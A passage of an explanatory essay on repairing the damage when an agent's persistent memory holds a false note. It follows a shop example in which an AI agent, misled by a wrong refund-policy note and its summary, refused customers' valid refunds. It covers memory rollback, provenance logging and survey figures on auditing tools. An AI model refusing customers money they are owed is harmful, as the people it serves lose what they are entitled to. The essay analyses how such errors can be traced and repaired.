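*ChronoMem* (2026) presents a version history for an agent's whole memory that lets a user return to an earlier state by describing it in ordinary language. At the shop, returning to an earlier state would remove the false note and the summary. It would also remove everything else the agent had learned since 1 October, unless someone merged the good notes back in. The system restores only the agent's memory, not databases or the outside world, so the customers would still not have their refunds.

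The shop can find those customers only if it recorded the right information beforehand. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace an agent's decisions, recommends logging what prompted each memory lookup, which notes it returned, where those notes came from and whether they were still valid. The log should also link each note to the tool calls, answers and later notes it influenced.

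In a simple version, the harness could number every note and record which notes were in the model's input for each request. An agent that handles 100 requests a day handles 4,200 in six weeks. If the false note or its summary was in the input for 120 of them, an employee could review those in 10 hours, at five minutes each. Without this record, she might have to review all 4,200, which would take 350 hours.

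Some of the 120 refusals will turn out to be right. A customer may have asked for a refund a year too late, for example, and the agent would have refused with or without the note. The log shows that the note was present but not whether it changed the answer, so the employee has to decide each request again under the correct policy. Rerunning the requests without the note could help her choose which to read first, but the answers might differ between runs for reasons unrelated to the note.

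Few systems support this kind of tracing and repair. *Always-On Agents*, the June 2026 survey of agents with lasting memory, sorted its 435 works by what they do with stored information. Of these, 269 cover retrieving it and 88 cover auditing how an agent used it. Some form of rollback appears in 27 works, but some of these only restore a stored fact or cancel a half-finished task. Undoing an outside effect, such as a payment, is rarer still.

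The survey recommends that every action carry a reference to the records that justified it. Without these references, someone who discovers a bad record cannot narrow down which decisions need repair. Correcting the records themselves is also difficult. In a benchmark by Jung and colleagues that the survey cites, memory systems scored 3% on tasks testing whether a change to one entry reached the entries that depended on it.

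These counts cover published research and may miss what companies have built privately. However, the survey also reviewed the public documentation of several commercial assistants and found much the same gap. Users can often view and delete what an assistant remembers, but the controls rarely show what the assistant derived from a memory or let users reverse an outside action that the memory influenced.

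The shop can still refund a customer who has kept her lamp. Another may have thrown hers away after the refusal, and she should get her money too, although the shop will never get the lamp back. Customers who didn't ask for a refund because a friend had been refused don't appear in any log, so the shop can reach them only by writing to everyone who bought a lamp in the sale.
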